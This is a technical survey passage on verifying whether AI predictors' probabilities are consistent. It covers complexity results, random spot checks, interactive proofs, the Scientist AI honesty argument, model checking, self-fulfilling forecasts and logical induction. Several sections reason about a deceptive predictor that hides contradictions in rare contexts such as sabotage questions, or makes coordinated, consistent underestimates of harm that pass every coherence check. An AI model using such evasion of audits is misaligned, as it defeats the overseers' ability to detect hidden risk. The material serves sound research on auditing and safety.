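| First-order logic over a fixed finite list | "None of these 500 patients has a risk above 0.1%" | Decidable, but the expanded claims can be very long | Anything about individuals not on the list |

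## Checking a predictor that can answer more questions than anyone can ask

Every check so far has started from written claims. A neural network is a program of fixed size that computes a probability whenever someone asks for one, and it has too many possible answers for anyone to write down. If someone gives it a hundred yes-or-no facts as context and asks about a combination of a hundred others, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible questions. Computer scientists call such a network a succinct representation of its answers.

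Such a predictor usually gives conditional probabilities. It might give the probability of a disease given the symptoms, and of the symptoms given the disease, without storing a joint distribution that would yield both. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) studies how hard it is to tell whether any joint distribution agrees with all the answers. Emerson models the predictor as a circuit that adds and multiplies whole numbers, takes bit strings *x* and *y* as input, and outputs a probability as a fraction. With an extra operation that picks the larger of two numbers, these circuits can simulate common kinds of neural network.

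### The four-point test

Suppose a predictor answers questions about rain and a train in both directions:

| Question | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain, given that the train is | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the train being, given rain | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the train being, given no rain | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first row implies that the train carries no information about the rain, but the other two rows imply that the rain carries information about the train. No joint distribution can produce all three rows, because independence is symmetric.

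Emerson uses a general test for such contradictions. Take any two values of *x* and any two values of *y*. If a joint distribution exists, then

p(x₁|y₁) p(y₁|x₂) p(x₂|y₂) p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) p(x₁|y₂) p(y₂|x₂) p(x₂|y₁)

The two sides are equal because multiplying both by p(x₁) p(x₂) p(y₁) p(y₂) turns each into the product of the same four joint probabilities. Each conditional probability is multiplied by the probability of its condition, which gives a joint probability.

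In the example, let x₁ be rain, x₂ no rain, y₁ a late train and y₂ a punctual one. The left side is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The right side is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24.

If no probability is zero and every such test passes, a joint distribution does exist. A checker can construct it by fixing one pair (x₀, y₀) and setting

p(x, y) = α × p(x|y) p(y|x₀) / ( p(x₀|y) p(y₀|x₀) )

where α makes the total 1. This formula always reproduces the predictor's answers about *x* given *y*. The four-point tests guarantee that it reproduces the answers about *y* given *x* as well.

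### Why finding a contradiction is hard

Each test needs only eight answers from the predictor, but if *x* and *y* have a hundred bits each, there are roughly 10¹²⁰ tests. The four values that fail a test are a short certificate of a contradiction, so the problem is in co-NP. For a finite list of stated probabilities, coherence had the short certificate instead, because such a list usually leaves most of the joint distribution open and the checker can choose a joint distribution with few atoms. Two complete families of positive conditional probabilities allow at most one joint distribution, and it gives every atom positive probability.

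Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle into a predictor. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula with *n* variables is true for every assignment of true and false to them. Here *x* stands for an assignment, and the predictor works as follows:

1. Given any *y*, all values of *x* are equally likely.
2. Given an *x* that makes the formula true, all values of *y* are equally likely.
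3. Given an *x* that makes the formula false, one value of *y* is twice as likely as each of the others. It is the value equal to *x*.

If the formula is always true, every answer fits a joint distribution in which all atoms are equally likely. If even one assignment makes the formula false, the answers contain a contradiction. A fast method for detecting contradictions in every predictor would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. The train example is the same construction with one variable and different labels.

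The contradiction can be large but extremely rare. Let *y* be either "late" or "on time", and let *x* describe the weather in a hundred bits, which allows about 10³⁰ kinds of weather. A predictor could give a late train a probability of 1/2 in all of them except one, where it gives 2/3.

### What changes when probabilities can be zero

Zeros can hide contradictions from the four-point test, because a product with a zero factor is always zero. Emerson cites an example by Arnold and Gokhale in which *x* and *y* have three values each and three of the nine combinations are impossible. The other six form a ring, in which each combination shares its *x* with one neighbour and its *y* with the other. The predictor makes neighbours with the same *x* equally likely, but each step between neighbours with the same *y* halves the probability, going round in one direction. After a full circuit, the starting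 combination would have to be one eighth as likely as itself. Every four-point test still passes, because both sides are zero.

With zeros, a checker has to consider longer rings, and some have exponentially many steps, so a certificate that listed one would be too long to read. A checker can still follow a ring with moderate memory by storing the starting point and the current point and tracking the ratio of their probabilities. The ratio may have too many digits to store, so Emerson's method picks a prime and counts how often it divides the numerator and denominator. The ratio is 1 exactly when every prime cancels. This puts the problem in PSPACE. Emerson also proves that it is PSPACE-complete, using the fact that it is already PSPACE-complete to decide whether two points are connected in a network that a small circuit describes.

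Zeros also make the question ambiguous, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. A lenient checker accepts any joint distribution that matches the predictor's answers wherever the distribution gives their conditions positive probability. A strict checker also requires the distribution to give positive probability to every combination that the predictor treats as possible. Both versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete. The lenient version could let a predictor contradict itself about a hypothetical disaster, as long as some joint distribution fits the rest of its answers and makes the disaster impossible.

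Neural networks usually compute their final probabilities with a formula called softmax, which gives exactly zero only through rounding, so the co-NP result is more relevant to most of them.

### A joint distribution that nobody can write down

A predictor can be coherent and still have a joint distribution too complicated to use. In one of Emerson's examples, *x* and *y* are *n*-bit numbers, and *y* always equals *x* or *x* + 1. Every conditional probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The possible pairs form a chain, each half as likely as the one before. When *n* = 100, the chain has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pairs, so the last pair's probability has a denominator with about that many binary digits.

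In other cases every joint probability is short enough to write down, but no small circuit can compute them all. Emerson's proof compares two problems. Deciding whether the conditional probabilities fit a joint distribution with short probabilities is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether they fit one that a small circuit can compute means deciding whether some small circuit agrees with the predictor on every input. That problem is in a class called Σ₂ᴾ, which most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE. If they are right, the two problems can't always have the same answer, so some joint distributions have short probabilities but no small circuit.

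A developer can guarantee coherence by starting with a joint distribution that is easy to compute and deriving every answer from it, but this also rules out some coherent predictors. Emerson concludes that designers face a trade-off between flexibility, fast computation and coherence, and should expect flexible, fast models to contradict themselves sometimes. *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* (2026) approximates a predictor's answers with a coherent joint distribution. If the original answers contradict one another, the approximation has to change some of them.

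These theorems describe only worst cases, but worst cases matter more than usual if the check is meant to catch a predictor that might be hiding something.

### Random spot checks

A checker who cannot run every test can run a random sample. If 0.1% of tests would fail, the chance that 3,000 random ones all pass is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. In general, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the failure rate.

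This works badly when a contradiction is confined to one context. In the example with a hundred bits of weather, a random four-point test finds the contradiction only if one of its two values of *x* is the exceptional one, and the chance of that is about one in 6 × 10²⁹. A checker who ran a billion tests a second for a century would have about one chance in 200 billion of finding it.

The result also depends on how the auditor chooses the questions. Random strings of letters are mostly gibberish, so an auditor of a language model will usually sample realistic questions instead. If the model contradicts itself only when asked about sabotage, and one question in a million is about sabotage, the sample could easily miss the contradictions, so the auditor should test those questions separately.

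#### Getting the developer to do most of the work

An auditor may want to verify a claimed failure rate, for which 3,000 tests may be too few. Suppose a developer claims that 2% of tests fail, and the auditor wants to catch a true rate of 3% or more. Estimating a rate to within a margin *g* takes a number of tests proportional to 1/*g*², or about 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the auditor can run only about 1/*g* of them. Their simplest protocol, applied to consistency tests, would go like this:

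1. The auditor chooses 10,000 tests at random.
2. The developer runs them and reports every result.
3. The auditor checks that the reported failure rate is close to the claimed one.
4. The auditor picks a few hundred of the tests at random, reruns them and compares the results.

To make 3% look like 2%, the developer would have to falsify about 100 of the 10,000 results. Rerunning 300 of the 10,000, chosen at random, would catch at least one false result about 95% of the time.

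The protocol assumes that the developer fixes the model before learning which tests the auditor has chosen, and that the developer can't predict which tests the auditor will rerun. Some consistency tests depend on a judgement, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, and the auditor and the developer may honestly disagree. Couteau and colleagues give a version for such cases that works if the margin *g* is more than twice the average disagreement.

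If the questions come from real users, the auditor still has to collect all 10,000 of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in general. If a public program generates the questions, the auditor needs to generate only the few that it reruns. A lottery draw could select the questions after the developer has fixed the model. The developer would then run the tests once, and any number of auditors could check the results. However, generated questions may differ from the ones people ask.

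Reducing the number of tests the auditor needs doesn't make a unique contradiction easier to find. Detecting one would require *g* to be around 10⁻³⁰, and even 1/*g* tests, or about 10³⁰, would be far too many.

### Proofs from an untrusted helper

An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. If the claim is true, an honest prover will almost certainly succeed, and if it is false, every prover will almost certainly fail.

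Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof whose verifier needs only polynomial time. Since Emerson's compatibility problems are in PSPACE, a powerful enough prover could convince an ordinary computer that all 10⁶⁰ of a predictor's answers are jointly consistent. This would rule out even a single contradiction. But the theorem does not limit the prover's computing time, and the verifier needs a description of the predictor's circuit, which companies seldom publish.

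Orr Paradise, Oliver Richardson, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser study consistency proofs for predictors in *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models* (2026). This is apparently the paper that the website Situational Intelligence listed in August 2026 as *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims*. According to Couteau and colleagues, the paper gives a proof system in which a polynomial-time verifier checks that a predictor's conditional probabilities are *approximately* consistent with some joint distribution. The verifier again needs the circuits. The system is an interactive version of a probabilistically checkable proof, a long proof that a verifier can check by reading it at a few randomly chosen places. The system does not conflict with Emerson's results, because the verifier has a prover's help and accepts approximate consistency.

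#### Proofs that consult people or databases

A proof system is doubly efficient if the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. Researchers have built such systems for ordinary computations, but many AI tasks also depend on an oracle, which is something the verifier can only consult, such as human judgement or the web. A predictor that users can question but not inspect is also an oracle.

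In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) seek a doubly efficient proof for computations that consult an oracle. Other researchers had already shown that no single-prover system can do this for every such computation. If one wrong answer from the oracle could change the result, the verifier has to check every answer.

The protocols by Chen and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption. One group of protocols assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. These protocols work roughly as follows:

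1. The prover records every question that the computation asks the oracle, together with the answers.
2. The prover and verifier run a proof that requires the verifier to read only a few entries in the record. It establishes that the record is *close* to one that would produce the claimed result.
3. The verifier puts the questions from those few entries to the real oracle and compares the answers.
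4. A separate proof confirms that the computation would really have asked those questions.

The remaining entries may contain a few errors, but by assumption these cannot change the result. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums at the start so that it cannot change the record during the proof. In one version, the number of questions for the oracle is proportional to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the result. That number does not grow with the length of the computation. This version is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

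The claim that a predictor never contradicts itself isn't robust, because changing one answer can make it false. The claim that fewer than 2% of a chosen set of tests fail is robust if the true rate is well below 2%. So these protocols could help verify that a predictor rarely contradicts itself, but not that it never does.

The other assumption is that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. The computation then doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier needs to consult the oracle only once. Databases can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for human judgement.

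Debate, an older proposal, needs neither assumption. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human or another weak verifier decides between them. But Chen and colleagues point out that debate assumes the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic.

#### Comparing two outcomes at a time

Another kind of proof concerns a single distribution that the verifier can sample from, such as the distribution of a model's complete outputs. In *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2026) let the verifier also make pairwise conditional queries, in which it names two outcomes and receives one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities. By repeating a query, the verifier can estimate how much more likely one outcome is than the other.

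These comparisons are not enough by themselves. Suppose a distribution is uniform over a thousand outcomes, and the prover claims that it is uniform over a million. Any two outcomes the verifier draws are equally likely, just as they would be if the claim were true. To detect the lie, the verifier must learn the actual probability of at least one outcome, which then serves as a reference for the others. The protocol by Biswas and colleagues uses the prover's help to establish a few such reference probabilities.

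For *N* possible outcomes, the number of queries the verifier needs grows only as a power of log *N*. Without a prover, checking some of the same properties takes at least about *N*^(1/3) queries. With a prover but only ordinary samples, the verifier needs about √*N* samples. The new protocol still requires the prover and verifier to exchange about √*N* pieces of data, which is 10¹⁵ for 10³⁰ outcomes.

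The method is also limited to properties that do not depend on what the outcomes are called, such as how many outcomes are possible or whether they are all equally likely. It does not cover the probability of harm, which depends on which outcomes are identified as harmful. And it assumes that a single joint distribution exists. If a predictor's conditional probabilities are incompatible, there is no such distribution for the prover to describe, so a verifier would have to establish consistency before using the method.

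### Why Scientist AI depends on consistent predictions

The proposed Scientist AI system relies on a predictor that estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a predictor could be safe because it would be honest. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend on its prior assumptions and the data, and never on the effects those answers would have, though an honest predictor can still be mistaken.

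The design first separates facts from reports, so "the bridge is safe" in a newspaper becomes "the newspaper claimed the bridge was safe." This is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals and opinions of the people it reads. The predictor then learns to approximate the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same evidence. Part of the training removes inconsistencies, drawing on Richardson's earlier work on measuring them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

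A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm an action could cause, including releasing the predictor's own answer. If the estimated log-odds of harm from releasing an answer exceed the log-odds of harm from giving no answer by more than a set threshold, the system gives no answer. The guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm.

#### The argument about coordinated deception

Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by underestimating harm. To cause the harms they consider, the predictor would have to make coordinated underestimates across many questions, not just give one wrong answer.

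Suppose a predictor gives a 0.1% chance that running a program will harm a hospital's patients. It also gives a 4% chance that the program will delete the hospital's records, and a 50% chance that a patient will be harmed if it does. Those last two answers imply at least a 2% chance of harm, which contradicts the first. To hide the contradiction, the predictor would have to change one of the two, and then its answers about backups, file permissions or what hospitals do without records might no longer fit. Each false answer requires more false answers, and some of those will be about things people can check.

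Bengio and colleagues group the predictors that training might produce by how well they meet the training objective. They assume that dangerous predictors are rare within each group before training begins, and that training does not systematically favour them. They prove that, under these and other conditions, training has only a small probability of producing a predictor whose use carries more than a specified level of risk even with the guardrail.

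How rare dangerous predictors are depends on how neural networks make errors, so counting possible combinations of answers can't settle it. The reason to expect them to be rare is that few of the many ways to answer a large set of questions contain the right combination of errors. If causing harm required a hundred independent answers to be too low, and each had an even chance of being too low, the probability would be about 10⁻³⁰. But a neural network's answers are not independent, because the same parameters produce all of them, so one general tendency to underestimate harm could lower all hundred at once.

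The argument also requires a stage that separates facts from reports. Bengio and colleagues specify what this stage must achieve but do not give a complete method for it. Another requirement is that no adversary selected the observations in the training data. The argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, or harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

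#### What consistency checks could add

The theorem is about the range of predictors that training might produce. Consistency checks can give a developer some evidence about the particular predictor they trained. If that predictor underestimates one risk without adjusting related answers, the contradiction is evidence that something is wrong.

Current language models are too inconsistent for small contradictions to be informative, since gaps as large as those in Potash's audit could easily hide a risk of one in a hundred. Even in a much more consistent predictor, a contradiction could occur in a context so rare that spot checks would almost never find it.

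#### A predictor can be consistently wrong

Coherence checks cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another, as Kato points out, so a predictor could pass them all and still underestimate every risk. For example, suppose we take an accurate joint distribution, delete every atom in which deploying the system leads to harm, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The result is a valid joint distribution in which the system never causes harm. A predictor that followed it would pass every four-point test, and an interactive proof of its consistency would be sound. For the program that deletes hospital records, it might give a probability near 1 that a backup will restore them in time. If the context ruled out backups, it would put its probability on other outcomes in which nobody gets hurt.

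A long series of coordinated errors can have a short description. Requiring a deceptive predictor to be consistent can make it extend a false answer to related questions, but cannot make it tell the truth. Bengio and colleagues' case against such a predictor rests instead on the claims that training pulls the predictor towards the probabilities the evidence supports and that nothing about training favours predictors with this particular error.

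The evidence could also be misleading. The guarantee is relative to the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the available data and prior assumptions. If those data contain no sign of a new hazard, an honest and perfectly consistent predictor may give it a very low probability.

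## Claims about changing beliefs and about the agent's own answers

The languages compared earlier describe one fixed set of probabilities. But an agent might claim that it could become 99% sure of something by Friday, or that a forecast will still be right after people have read it. Checking such claims requires a model of how the world changes, what the agent sees and, in some cases, how people respond to its answers.

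### Claims about a known system

Suppose a computer handles requests. At each step, it serves a waiting request with probability 0.9, keeps it waiting with probability 0.09, and loses it with probability 0.01. Served and lost requests stay as they are.

| From | To waiting | To served | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Served | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for claims about such chains. One PCTL claim is that the computer serves a waiting request within two steps with probability at least 0.98. A model checker, a program that decides whether a claim is true in a given model, can work backwards from the goal:

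1. With no steps left, the chance of success is 1 for a served request and 0 for the others.
2. With one step left, a waiting request has a chance of 0.9.
3. With two steps left, its chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.981, so the claim is true.

If the claim has no step limit, the checker solves an equation instead. The chance *x* that the computer eventually serves a waiting request satisfies *x* = 0.9 + 0.09*x*, so *x* is 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. The claim that this chance is at least 0.99 is therefore false.

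Claims can also contain other claims, as in "with probability at least 0.95, the system soon reaches a state from which it will probably recover". *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) explains that the checker starts with the innermost claim, marks the states where it holds, and treats the mark as a simple fact about each state. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) notes that this always gives an exact answer on a finite chain. According to *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011), the checking time grows in proportion to the length of the claim and as a fixed power of the number of states. But the number of states, like the number of atoms, can double with each yes-or-no component.

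Model checking is easier than the consistency problems described earlier because the checker is given a distribution and doesn't have to search for one that fits the claims. But the result can be wrong if the model is inaccurate. For example, if the real computer loses 2% of waiting requests at each step and keeps 8% waiting, the two-step probability is 0.972 and the claim is false.

### Adding an observer

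PCTL describes chances from a known state, but an agent usually sees only part of the state and updates its probabilities as it learns more. A computer security designer, for example, may want to prove that watching an exchange doesn't change an eavesdropper's probabilities for a password. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2016) studies claims about such updates by adding observers to a Markov chain. Each state produces an observation, and an observer's probability for an event is the probability of that event given what the observer remembers.

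The probability an observer assigns can depend heavily on how much the observer remembers. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and its condition never changes. Every hour, a warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. An observer who remembers only the current observation and the time assigns a probability of 0.8 to a fault whenever the light is on. An observer with perfect recall, who remembers every observation, multiplies the odds of a fault by four each time the light comes on. If the light comes on in each of the first three hours, the odds reach 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985.

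At any hour, the forgetful observer can have only two probabilities for a fault, one for each state of the light. For an observer with perfect recall, the number of histories it might have seen doubles every hour, and in more complicated systems each history can lead to a different probability.

In this example, an observer with perfect recall could at some point become more than 99% sure that the machine is faulty, because four hours with the light on are enough. But van der Meyden and Patra prove that no algorithm can decide claims of this form for every finite chain. A checker that searches longer and longer histories will eventually find one that makes the claim true if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever.

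The proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Some of its states are accepting states, and a word's acceptance probability is the chance that the automaton ends in one of them. Other researchers had already shown that no algorithm can always decide whether some word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. Van der Meyden and Patra turn an automaton into an observer's problem as follows:

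1. At each step, the chain picks a letter at random, with all letters equally likely, and moves the automaton accordingly.
2. The observer sees the letter but not the automaton's state.
3. The event in question is that the automaton is in an accepting state.

Because the chain picks letters without regard to the automaton's state, the observer learns from each letter only which set of transition probabilities applied. After seeing a word, an observer with perfect recall therefore assigns the event that word's acceptance probability. Every word has some chance of appearing, so the observer could become more than 99% sure if and only if some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99. An algorithm for the observer's problem would therefore also solve the automaton problem.

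Neither perfect recall nor unbounded time causes this difficulty alone. Checking is decidable if claims are only about what an observer with perfect recall *knows*, and not about probabilities. It is also decidable if claims concern only a fixed number of steps ahead, since there are then finitely many histories to examine.

With a fixed number of observations, claims can even be about one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. One example in Milch and Koller's *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2000) is the claim that Iraq gives at least a 0.3 probability to the United States becoming 90% sure that Iraq has acquired anthrax, if Iraq starts developing a missile. Their algorithm adds a true-or-false variable for each belief claim to a Bayesian network, which is a compact description of a joint distribution. Whether a claim is true depends on what the agent has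 seen, and the algorithm ignores observations that make no difference. It can often avoid listing every possible state of the world.

#### Why forgetting doesn't solve the problem

Van der Meyden and Patra point out that an algorithm for deciding whether the forgetful observer's probability is ever exactly *c* would solve the Skolem problem, which has been open since the 1930s. The problem is to find an algorithm that can always decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. In such a sequence, each value is a fixed weighted sum of a few earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The probability that a Markov chain is in a given state at time *t* also follows a linear recurrence.

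Most thresholds are easy to check. In many chains the probabilities settle towards a limit, so if the limit is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the checker needs to examine only the steps before the values settle close to 0.6. Thresholds at or very near a limit are hard because the values may keep crossing them forever by smaller and smaller amounts. In 2006, Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko gave an algorithm that works for all thresholds outside a difficult set, which the checker can make as small as desired but not always empty.

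If claims can multiply probabilities from different times, the problem is undecidable, even for one fixed four-state chain. By choosing the times, an agent can encode any equation between polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has whole-number solutions.

### Programs that act on beliefs

An agent's beliefs can also determine what it does next. A belief program gives a robot instructions that refer to the robot's own probabilities, such as "keep using the sensor until you are confident of your position". Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, ask when a checker can verify what such a program will do.

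In their example, a robot looks for coffee at position 2 on a line. The robot is at position 0, but it gives equal probabilities to positions 0 and 1. When it tries to move one unit east, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays put, and it can't tell which happened. After one attempt, it gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to positions 0, 1 and 2. It then uses a coffee sensor that it believes is perfect, but the sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the robot is one unit away from the coffee.

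The claim being checked is that, with probability at least 0.05, the robot will be certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. This happens if the robot moves to position 1 and the sensor gives a false alarm, which together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The claim is therefore true for this starting position, although the robot's certainty is mistaken. But the program specifies only that the robot starts at position 0 or to its left. From further left, the robot can't get close enough in time, so the claim is false for the program as a whole.

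Liu and Lakemeyer show that verification is undecidable in general by using a robot's actions to represent the letters of a probabilistic automaton. The result holds even if each action always has the same effects, as long as the probabilities of those effects can depend on the current state. It also holds if those probabilities are fixed and the robot has no sensors, as long as the effects can depend on the state. Whether verification is decidable when both the effects and their probabilities are fixed remains open.

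An algorithm can check these claims if every claim has a step limit and no claim about the probability of an outcome contains another such claim. The robot may have infinitely many possible starting positions, but with a step limit they fall into finitely many types. The coffee example has three: position 0, position −1 and everything further left. The checker builds a finite model for each type and runs an ordinary model checker on it. It can then verify that a robot will probably be certain within two steps, but not that the robot will eventually be certain, because that claim has no step limit.

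### Forecasts that change what they predict

In all these examples, the agent's probabilities depend on the world, and at most its own actions depend on them. If other people read the probabilities, the world can depend on them too. A public forecast *p* is self-consistent if it is still right once people know it:

P(event, given that the answer is *p*) = *p*

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is at most 0.5, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 0.05. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.95. Only 0.05 and 0.95 are self-consistent forecasts.

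Suppose a road will be jammed if the published probability of a jam is below 0.5, and clear otherwise because drivers will avoid it. No published probability is self-consistent. Publishing a value below 0.5 makes a jam certain, so the correct value would have been 1. Publishing 0.5 or higher prevents a jam, so the correct value would have been 0.

The road has no self-consistent forecast because drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if a forecast of *p* made the chance of a jam 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.5 would be right. There can be more than one self-consistent forecast, even when the chance changes continuously.

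In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries more about a question having several answers than about the forecast's influence. People ask for forecasts because they want to act on them. But a forecaster that can choose between 0.05 and 0.95 effectively chooses whether the bank is likely to survive.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't expose a bad choice. If the forecaster says 0.95 about many such banks, about 95% of them will fail, and the forecasts will look well calibrated. The Brier score doesn't separate the two answers either, because 0.95 and 0.05 both have an expected score of 0.0475. If panic led to failure only 80% of the time, an answer of 0.8 would have an expected score of 0.16. A forecaster trained to minimise its score would then have a reason to prefer 0.05, but only because calm banks are easier to predict.

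A checker who knows how people would respond to every possible answer can easily test whether an answer is self-consistent. But in practice, the checker sees only what happened after the answer the forecaster gave.

#### Asking what would happen without the answer

Researchers in the Scientist AI programme have suggested asking counterfactual questions, such as how likely a jam would be if nobody saw the forecast. Such a question normally has a single answer, so the forecaster can't choose between several. Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world where nobody sees the forecast, when in fact people do. If the road would certainly be jammed without a forecast, the answer is a probability of 1. Drivers who read it then stay away, and anyone who took it as a prediction of that day's traffic is misled.

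The objection is strong when the public reads the forecast, but weaker when one person uses it privately and has little effect on the event. Counterfactual forecasts are also comparatively easy to test. The checker can withhold a random sample and compare it with what happens, which gives the usual statistical evidence after finitely many cases. The forecasts that people read remain untested, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

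#### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig's own proposal is that the forecaster should report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of the event after the forecaster reports the set *C*, and let *f*(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, be the chance if it gives no answer. The forecaster should report the smallest set for which

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a subset of *C* }

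The subsets matter because a reader may narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. The equation ensures that any such reading gives a chance in the reported set, and that every chance in the set comes from at least one reading.

The forecaster can build the set in rounds, starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the chances that reporting its subsets would produce. If the bank's depositors would stay calm without a forecast, the first round gives {0.05}. Reporting that set leads to a chance of 0.05 again, so the process stops. If they would panic without a forecast, the process gives {0.95}. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent number. Under that rule, the forecaster would report both 0.05 and 0.95, provided depositors who saw both reacted as they would to one or the other. Someone still has to choose between the two rules, but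 can do so before anyone asks about the bank.

For the road, the first round gives {1}, because without a forecast the road would be jammed. Reporting {1} keeps drivers away, so the next round adds 0. If drivers who see both numbers either all come or all stay away, {0, 1} is the final answer. The method finds an answer even though no single number is self-consistent, and Heitzig proves that such an answer always exists. But the answer isn't very useful here, since drivers learn from it only that a jam is either certain or impossible. If the forecaster may report only intervals, the answer becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1.

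The exact set can take infinitely many rounds to build. If the forecaster reports intervals and rounds their ends outwards to two decimal places, the process stops after about a hundred rounds at most, because every round before the last makes the interval at least 0.01 wider. The result satisfies the equation to within 0.01. A checker can confirm all this in finite time, but only by taking the forecaster's estimates of *f* for granted. Most of these estimates concern answers that nobody will ever give, and Heitzig lists how to make them as an open question.

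### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent whose language lets it refer to its own probabilities can run into the same problem without publishing anything. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is below 1/2". If the agent gives H a probability of 0.3 and knows this exactly, it must be certain that H is true, so its probability should be 1. If it gives H a probability of 0.5 or 0.7 and knows this exactly, it must be certain that H is false, so its probability should be 0. A coherent agent therefore can't always know its own probabilities exactly.

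H is a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Alfred Tarski used that paradox to prove that a sufficiently expressive language can't define which of its own sentences are true. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They require the agent to know its probabilities only to within open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. For any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*:

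if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

This forces the agent to give H a probability of exactly 1/2. If it gave 0.3, it would be certain that its probability was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore that H was true, which contradicts the 0.3. A probability of 0.7 fails in the same way. At 1/2, the agent is certain that its probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower open interval around 1/2. But it is not certain which side of 1/2 its probability is on. It gives a probability of 1/2 to being below, which is also its probability for H.

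This kind of uncertainty doesn't help the traffic forecaster, because drivers respond to the exact number they read.

Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence. As Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists but doesn't show how to compute it. A checker can still find violations in a finite list of answers. If an agent gives φ a probability of 0.3 and gives only 0.8 to "my probability for φ is between 0.2 and 0.4", it has broken the principle. Finding no violation in the list doesn't show whether the agent satisfies the principle for the infinitely many other sentences.

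A more ambitious requirement is that the agent give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including those it can't prove. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth. No program could compute these probabilities either, since a formula of arithmetic can define anything a program computes.

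### Logical induction

A computable method has to allow for uncertainty about logic. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't done the calculation can't meet this standard. It has the same difficulty with its own future answers, because they are the results of calculations it hasn't finished.

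In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

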